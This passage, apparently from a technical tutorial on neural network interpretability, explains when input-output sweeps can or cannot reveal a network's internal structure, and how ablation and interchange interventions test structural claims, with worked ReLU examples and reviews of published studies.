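He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units each. The networks read six binary digits and, after each digit, reported whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find out which units carried the current answer, the researchers replaced the activations of a set of units with those produced by a different sequence, then checked whether later answers followed the replacement. The smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three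 units in nineteen networks and four units in one network.

This match in behaviour is weaker than the twins' match. Perfect accuracy determines which answer each network ranks highest but not its output probabilities, so a sweep of the raw outputs might distinguish some of the 30. The sizes of the smallest sufficient sets also depend on the 90% threshold. In one network, the best set of three units rose past 90% between two training checkpoints, so the smallest sufficient set shrank from four units to three, although accuracy was 100% at both checkpoints. A set that works 89% of the time may hardly differ from one that works 91% of the time. The number of trials needed to tell which side of the threshold a set is on grows with the inverse square of its distance from the threshold, so a set one percentage point away takes about 25 times as many trials to classify as a set five points away.

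### When the outputs do fix the weights

Many theorems, however, show that a network's complete input-output function can determine its weights. Sussmann proved this in 1992 for networks with one layer of tanh units, provided that no smaller network computes the same function. The weights are then unique, except that two hidden units can be swapped along with their weights, and the signs of all of a unit's weights can be reversed because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). In 1993, Albertini and Sontag proved a similar result for recurrent networks with smooth activation functions. It relies on the response to input sequences over time, whereas the recurrent network and the chain match at only one delay.

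Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) explain in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* that the earlier theorems come with "genericity conditions", which exclude networks with special weights. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* extends the result to deeper tanh networks and states such conditions explicitly, such as that every unit's constant must be non-zero and that no two units in a layer may have constants with the same absolute value. The second condition excludes exact copies of a unit within a layer, whose outgoing weights affect the output only through their sum.

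ReLU networks have a different ambiguity. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved that this rescaling and the reordering of units can be the only ambiguities. Their theorem covers networks with one output, at least two units in each hidden layer, and layers that never widen from input to output. For every such architecture, they constructed a network whose function determines its weights, up to rescaling and reordering, among all "general" networks of that architecture, a class that includes almost all of them.

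The proof relies on kinks, which can locate hidden units. In the earlier three-unit network, for example, yA has a kink along the line a + b = 1, so a hidden unit must switch there. Since yB has no kink there, the unit feeds only task A.

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) presents an algorithm based on this for networks with several layers. It runs the network along random lines through the input space and locates each change of slope, where a unit switches on or off, by testing more points around it. It then works out the boundary along which that unit switches and tests distant points to see whether the boundary stays straight. A first-layer unit switches along a flat boundary that crosses the whole input space. The boundary of a unit in a later layer bends where it meets that of an earlier unit, and the weight between them can be worked out from the size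 of the bend. In small networks, including some trained to recognise handwritten digits, the algorithm recovered the first layer very accurately, as well as most of the second layer in networks with two.

More recent theorems cover more architectures. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023) covers those whose layers are all at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, require only that the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two. They prove that each such architecture has a region of weight settings, not just isolated points, where the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling.

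The twins have two inputs and four hidden units, so their architecture qualifies, but their particular weights are the problem. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) emphasises that how far a network's function determines its weights varies between weight settings of the same architecture.

Phuong and Lampert require that, before the ReLU is applied, no two units compute multiples of the same linear function. Both twins violate this condition, since h₁ and h₂ receive a and −a in the separate network, and a + b and −a − b in the mixed network. The theorem also doesn't cover the twins' architecture, because they widen from two inputs to four hidden units and have two outputs. Rolnick and Körding assume that the output changes from one linear function to another whenever a unit switches on or off. In the twins it never does, so their method has no visible kinks to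 start from.

Removing spare units wouldn't solve the problem, because neither twin has any. Without a bypass, a ReLU network needs at least four hidden units to output a and b over the whole plane, because each kink must be cancelled by another and there are two independent directions. Grillo and Montúfar show that different networks can share a function without such exact cancellation. Some deeper networks with no removable units compute the same function as a continuous family of others, and this remains true after any small change to their weights.

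### Why ordinary sweeps fall short of the theorems

A **limited range** can hide the difference between two networks even when kinks are visible. With a and b between 0 and 1, the three-unit network computes yA = ReLU(a) + 0.5 · ReLU(a + b − 1). A different network with three units gives exactly the same answers in that range:

yA = 1.5 · ReLU(a) + 0.5 · ReLU(b) + 0.5 · ReLU(1 − a − b) − 0.5

If both networks compute yB = ReLU(b), all their outputs match over the original sweep. The kink is on the same line, but in the second network the shared unit is active on the opposite side of it, and task B's own unit also feeds task A. The kink alone does not show either difference. A wider sweep shows that the networks differ, because at a = −1 and b = 0 the first gives yA = 0 and the second gives yA = 0.5.

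A **finite grid** leaves gaps between its points. For example, three hidden units can add the following to an output:

ReLU(a − 0.51) − 2 · ReLU(a − 0.52) + ReLU(a − 0.53)

This function has a small peak between 0.51 and 0.53 and is zero everywhere else. A grid with a spacing of 0.05 misses the peak. Rolnick and Körding's method can narrow in on a kink because it uses each result to choose the next input, but it first has to detect that the slopes on either side differ.

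Matching the curves only to within a tolerance weakens the conclusion further. The theorems require the functions to be exactly equal, and they exclude networks like the twins as rare exceptions. But a network can be close to an exception. Suppose each of the twins' hidden units has a constant of 0.01, so that h₁ in the separate network becomes ReLU(a + 0.01). The kinks no longer cancel exactly, so the two networks compute different functions. But their outputs differ by at most 0.01 on any input, so an investigator who ignores differences below 0.02 would still call them identical. Whether similar functions must have similar weights is a separate question, which Phuong and Lampert call inverse stability.

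Large networks usually have redundant units. Adding a unit with no outgoing weight doesn't change the function the network computes, and neither does copying a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both. If an input is zero throughout the training data and the sweep, its weights can take any value without affecting the results. The weight between two useful units can also be undetermined. If the earlier unit is always off when the later one is on, a small change to the weight between them doesn't affect the output.

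The investigator may also not know the **architecture**. If connections bypass the hidden layer, as in the compressed-computation model, a network could output a and b without using any of its hidden units. It could also pass ReLU(a) through ten more layers unchanged, since ReLU(ReLU(a)) = ReLU(a). But the investigator can sometimes infer depth from the outputs. Grillo and Montúfar show that most architectures have a region of weight settings whose functions a shallower network cannot compute unless its own weights take special values.

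The kink method requires a piecewise-linear activation function and exact outputs. Rolnick and Körding note that adding noise to the outputs makes it fail. Many networks, including most of the recurrent ones used in cued tasks, use smooth activation functions, which have no kinks.

### What an output sweep can refute, support or leave open

Output sweeps provide much better evidence that a network combines its inputs than that it keeps them separate. If each hidden unit in a one-layer network takes either a or b but never both, every output has the form f(a) + g(b), which has an interaction contrast of zero. A nonzero contrast therefore means that at least one hidden unit takes both inputs or, in a deeper network, that a unit in some layer combines information from both. But a contrast of zero doesn't show that the inputs stay separate, since the mixed network has hidden units that take both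 inputs and still produces a contrast of zero.

The table is for an investigator who knows the network is an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer and who records its raw outputs without noise.

| Claim | What an output sweep can do | Evidence or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| yA does not depend on b | Refute | Two runs that differ only in b give different values of yA |
| yA is a sum of separate functions of a and b | Refute | An interaction contrast is not zero |
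| Each hidden unit takes only one task's input | Refute | The same non-zero contrast |
| The hidden layer has only two units | Refute | The outputs have kinks along three different lines |
| b changes yA by less than 0.05 in normal use | Support | Many held values and realistic inputs all give smaller changes |
| yA follows a given formula within the range | Support | The formula also predicts runs that were not used to choose it |
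| A hidden unit switches along a + b = 1 | Support | Kinks appear on that line at several values of b |
| Tasks with no measured cross-task effect or interaction use separate units | Leave open | The separate and mixed networks have the same outputs |
| The network has no redundant units | Leave open | Units with no outgoing weight do not affect the outputs |
| Training task A further will not change task B | Leave open | The same training step changes yB in only one of the twins |

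Recording the hidden units as well would distinguish the twin networks and show the redundant units' activity. Removing h₁ would also distinguish them, because it would impair only task A in one network and both tasks in the other.

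## Testing a structural claim after a sweep

A sweep may suggest that a hidden unit serves only task A. Four further checks can test this kind of claim, and each rules out an alternative explanation that the checks requiring less work leave open.

| Check, from cheapest to most expensive | Extra runs | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Record the hidden units during the sweep | None | The tasks look separate only because shared units cancel in the outputs |
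| Inspect the weights | None | The unit ignores b only at the values in the sweep |
| Repeat the sweep with the unit removed (ablation) | One sweep for each unit or set of units | The unit responds to a, but nothing later in the network uses it |
| Replace its activation with the value from another input (interchange intervention) | One run for each pair of inputs | Task A needs the unit, but the unit doesn't carry a |

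Recording the hidden units distinguishes the separate twin network from the mixed one, but it covers only the inputs in the sweep. If a and b stay between 0 and 1, a unit that computes ReLU(a + b − 3) outputs zero throughout the sweep and looks dead, but the investigator can see from its incoming weights that it receives both inputs. In a network with more than one hidden layer, the investigator usually has to intervene as well.

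### Repeating the sweep under ablation

The simplest ablation fixes a hidden unit's activation at zero. At a = 1 and b = 0.5, both networks give yA = 1 and yB = 0.5. Removing ReLU(a) from the separate network gives yA = 0 and yB = 0.5, so only task A's output changes. In the mixed network, the four activations are 1.5, 0, 0.5 and 0. Removing the first, ReLU(a + b), gives yA = 0.25 and yB = −0.25, so both outputs change.

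A single input isn't enough, as a sweep of a with b held at 0.5 shows:

| a | Both intact: yA, yB | Separate without ReLU(a) | Mixed without ReLU(a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1, 0.5 | −1, 0.5 | −1, 0.5 |
| 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | −0.25, 0.25 |
| 1 | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, −0.25 |

At a = −1, both units are already off, so removing them changes nothing.

Sweeping b in the ablated networks reveals a cross-task effect in the mixed network. With a held at 1, yA in the intact mixed network is 1 for every b. Without ReLU(a + b), yA falls from 0.5 to 0 as b rises from 0 to 1. In the intact network, b changes the contributions of two units to yA, but these changes cancel. In the ablated separate network, yA stays at 0 for every b.

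### Interchange interventions

Ablation can show that a task depends on a unit, but not what information the unit carries. For example, a unit that stays at 1 for every input might supply a constant that task A depends on. Removing the unit would damage task A, even though the unit carries no information about a.

An interchange intervention can separate these cases. It copies the activations of chosen units from one run into another, as in the studies of arithmetic. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) calls the first run's input the source and the second run's input the base. Swapping the constant unit has no effect, because its value is the same for both inputs.

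Suppose the claim is that the first two hidden units together carry a and nothing else. Take a = 1, b = 0.5 as the base and a = −1, b = 0 as the source. If the claim is right, replacing the two units' base values with their source values should change yA to −1 and leave yB at 0.5. This happens in the separate network. The mixed network gives yA = −0.25 and yB = −0.75, which refutes the claim for that network. Both units must be swapped at once, because swapping only ReLU(a) in the separate network would give yA = 0.

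The source input can also be swept. As its a varies over the grid, yA should follow the original response curve, and as its b varies, neither output should change. The codeword swap test on the fourth-power network was an intervention of this general kind.

In a network with a task cue, some swaps have no correct answer. *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* describes transformers trained on several tasks with different vocabularies, where swapping the cue could leave the new task with tokens outside its vocabulary. The reference program replaced those tokens with random valid ones, which gave the swap a defined but somewhat arbitrary answer.

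### How ablation misleads

**Backup units** can make an important unit look useless. Suppose a first-layer unit computes h = ReLU(a), and a second-layer unit computes r = ReLU(a − h), reading a directly as well as h. The output is yA = h + r. When a is positive, r is zero and yA comes entirely from h. If the investigator removes h, r rises to a and yA doesn't change. The investigator has to remove both units to see that task A depends on them.

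Language models show similar behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on attention heads that contribute more when researchers ablate other important heads. Evan suspected that training could even encourage backups if it disabled only one spare component at a time, so he disabled each spare component with a probability of 50%. He didn't test whether backups had formed.

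**The replacement value** also affects the result. If a is spread evenly between −1 and 1, ReLU(a) averages 0.25. At a = −1 the unit is off, so setting it to zero changes nothing, but setting it to its mean moves yA in the separate network from −1 to −0.75. The replacement causes that whole change, so it isn't evidence that the unit matters at a = −1.

The same example puts the network in a state outside its normal range. ReLU(a) is now 0.25 while ReLU(−a) is 1. Each value is ordinary on its own, but no input makes both positive. Averages often create such combinations. Partly for this reason, *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) compares outputs with the output for a randomly drawn example rather than with the mean output.

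Interchange interventions use values that really occur, but swapping only some of the units can still produce an impossible combination. Adding to or subtracting from several units at once can also give individual units impossible values. In the mixed network at a = 1, b = 0.5, subtracting 1 from the first and third units and adding 1 to the second and fourth changes yA to −1 and leaves yB at 0.5, as if only a had changed. But the activations are now 0.5, 1, −0.5 and 1, and a ReLU unit can't be negative. The real input a = −1, b = 0.5 gives 0, 0.5, 0 and 1.5. The intervention shows that the outgoing weights can separate the tasks, but it puts the hidden layer in a state that no input produces. Comparing the altered activations with those recorded in the sweep would reveal the problem.

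### Removing many units at once

Removing units one at a time can miss those that have backups, which is a reason to remove units in sets. However, the number of possible sets doubles with each additional unit. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines a probability distribution over these sets. A mask represents each set by specifying which units to keep and which to set to zero. Ordinary ablation measures how well the network performs a task under a given mask. The Bayesian method instead estimates which masks are likely, given that the network performs the task correctly.

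Each mask's weight is its odds, p/(1 − p), divided by the total odds over all masks, where p is the accuracy under that mask. A mask with 95% accuracy therefore gets 19 times the weight of a mask with 50% accuracy. A necessary unit is present in masks that carry nearly all of the weight, a harmful unit in masks that carry almost none, and an irrelevant unit in masks that carry half.

The joint distribution over masks can reveal a backup pair that removing one unit at a time would miss. Suppose accuracy is 95% if at least one of the two units is present and 50% if both are missing. The three masks that keep at least one unit each have a weight of 19, and the mask that removes both has a weight of 1. Each unit is present in 66% of the weighted masks, which makes it look only mildly important. But among the masks that leave out the first unit, the second is present in 95%, which shows that it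 acts as a backup.

Nam and colleagues applied the method to ten trained copies of a network that receives an animal and a task cue and predicts the animal's features. Each of its 36 tasks covers one class of feature, such as behaviour. They masked the units that represent the task. There are 24 of these units, so there are about 16.8 million possible masks. Zero was a reasonable replacement value because training had included a "null task", represented by zeros, for which the correct output was no features.

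They then tried to infer the task from the mask. A single unit typically reduced the uncertainty about the task by roughly 4%, while a whole mask reduced it by an average of 82.6%. They concluded that the network represents tasks with groups of units and that each unit contributes to several tasks.

The first part of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Suppose a unit is necessary for one task and irrelevant to the other 35. It is present in nearly all of the weighted masks for its own task and in half of those for every other task. Learning that the unit is present therefore raises the probability that the mask belongs to its own task from 1 in 36 to only about 1 in 18.5, which reduces the uncertainty about the task by less than 1%. A completely specialised unit would score even lower than the units in the study, so a low score doesn't show that tasks share a unit. Listing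 how often each unit is present for each task would test this more directly.

Dependence between units was weak overall. The uncertainty in the whole mask was only 4.6% below the sum of the separate units' uncertainties. But among 24 units, a backup pair like the one above would lower the total by only about 1%, so there could still be several such pairs. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one small model and one dataset, and that larger networks would need approximations.

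### Different circuits, same behaviour

Even a successful ablation doesn't show that the remaining units are the only ones that could perform the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this question with circuits, which are subsets of a model's internal connections that are enough to perform a task. They used five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and a copying task. The prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target.

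The rule stayed the same while the words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. An automated method found a circuit for each condition by testing connections one at a time. It replaced the activation passing through each connection with the activation from a prompt without the repetition, and removed the connection if the model's prediction hardly changed. Three extractions per condition gave 75 circuits.

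The circuits looked specialised because those for rarer words were larger in every model above 70 million parameters, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap was 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands. The difference was statistically reliable, but repeated extractions from the same band were also very different from each other.

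The functional tests showed little specialisation. Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections found in only one band to those common to all conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band. In models above 70 million parameters, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' performance.

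Another test used interchange interventions that didn't depend on the circuits. In the four larger models, replacing the internal state at the end of one prompt with the state from another made the model produce the second prompt's target at least 94% of the time. Whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference.

To check that their tests could detect specialisation, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on a cue. In six of these networks, direct ablation had already shown that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated extractions of the same rule's circuit, and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct.

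The main experiment left an advantage of 2 to 3 percentage points on the original band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the choice of replacement value, because it disappeared when they replaced activations with zero. The evidence for this explanation is weak. In the three largest models, zero ablation reduced the benefit of the added connections to less than half a point on every band, so there was hardly any advantage left to measure. With mean ablation, the gap in those models was 5 to 7 points, larger than in the main experiment, although not statistically significant. The advantage is small either way, and the main finding doesn't depend on explaining it. The study also treats attention heads and blocks of hidden units as single components, so it doesn't show whether different bands use different hidden units within a block.

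Sweeps over narrow grids can produce the same illusion. In the network where yA = h + r, an investigator who removes unnecessary units one by one could keep h on one grid and r on another, depending on which unit they tested first. Each reduced network would still give the right answer on both grids, so the difference would not be evidence of how the network treats the two ranges.

Sometimes searches on two grids find different units because the network uses different units in each range. In the three-unit network, a search with a and b below 0.5 would discard the shared unit, which yA depends on when both are above 0.5. Testing the remaining units on the higher grid would reveal the omission. An investigator who finds different units on two grids should test each set on the other grid, and repeat the search on each grid to see how much the result varies by chance.

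The test must also keep only the units or connections in the claim. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each selected component, the accuracy of the shared core rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. Keeping extra connections can make an incomplete account look complete.

### Calibration on networks with a known structure

Like the sweep itself, these checks need testing on networks whose structure is known. *Tracr* describes a compiler that turns a readable program into a transformer, so the checks' results can be compared with the program. However, Gupta and colleagues point out that most of the weights and activations in these transformers are zero, so a method that works on them might fail on a normally trained network.

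To get more realistic test cases, Gupta and colleagues trained 86 transformers to follow known circuits. During training, they performed the same interchange intervention on the network and on the intended circuit, and penalised any difference between the outputs. Components outside the circuit could still affect the answer, so they also swapped the activations of those components and penalised any change. An investigator testing a claim about a sweep should likewise intervene on the units that supposedly don't matter as well as on those that do.

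Even these circuits are known only for inputs from the task. On other inputs, the unused components may behave differently, so the benchmark can't be used to calibrate a sweep that goes far outside the training range. Within that range, it can reveal differences between methods that are hard to compare otherwise. The automated method that Bayat Makou and colleagues used clearly outperformed one that selects whole components, while the difference had been much less clear on ordinary models.

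Evan extended the approach to several tasks in one transformer. The tasks' circuits use separate attention heads but pass through the same block of hidden units. An investigator could use these networks to test whether a sweep detects that the tasks share the block, but not yet to test claims about single hidden units, because Evan didn't check whether the tasks use the same units within the block or divide them up.

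Chrisman and colleagues used four toy models to test a method for finding directions in a network's weights that each matter for only some inputs. In one model, ten inputs pass through five hidden units to ten outputs, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The method found one direction for each input, and the coefficients recovered from them closely matched the true ones (r² = 0.92). In another model, groups of five inputs were always active together, and the method found one direction for each group. The hardest model had four hidden layers and squared each of its five inputs. The method again found one direction per input, but its reconstruction error was 32%, compared with 6.4% for the weighted sums. Chrisman and colleagues think a setting they kept the same for all the models caused much of this error.

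These toy models provide weaker calibration than planted circuits. Their designers chose the function and had good reasons to expect a certain structure, but the weights came from ordinary training. The compressed-computation network shows that such expectations can be wrong. If a method's result differs from the expected structure, either the method or the expectation could be wrong.

The three-unit network is still a good first test for a sweep of a small network. The twins test whether the checks can detect mixing that isn't visible in the outputs, and the backup pair tests whether the ablations include sets of units. It helps if someone else chooses which network to analyse and reveals the answer afterwards.

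### What to report

A report of a sweep should contain enough detail for another person to repeat it and see which evidence supports each claim. The examples in this table describe an imaginary two-task network.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Grid | a from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 |
| Held values | b at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 |
| Outputs read | yA and yB as raw numbers, and all 20 hidden units |
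| Seeds | Ten trained networks, each plotted separately, with their untrained starting states for comparison |
| Coverage of the training distribution | 60 of the 105 grid points have a training example within 0.1, and the plots mark the rest |
| Intervention behind each structural claim | Claim: the units with weights to yA carry only a. Test: swap in their activations from 50 other inputs. Result: yA follows the source's value to within 0.02 and yB changes by less than 0.01 in nine of the ten networks |

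For an ablation, the last entry should specify the replacement value and whether the investigator removed units one at a time or in groups. The report should also include interventions that contradicted the claim, such as the one on the tenth network in the example. Without an intervention, the investigator can still describe how the outputs respond to the sweep, but should present any account of the hidden units as a hypothesis.
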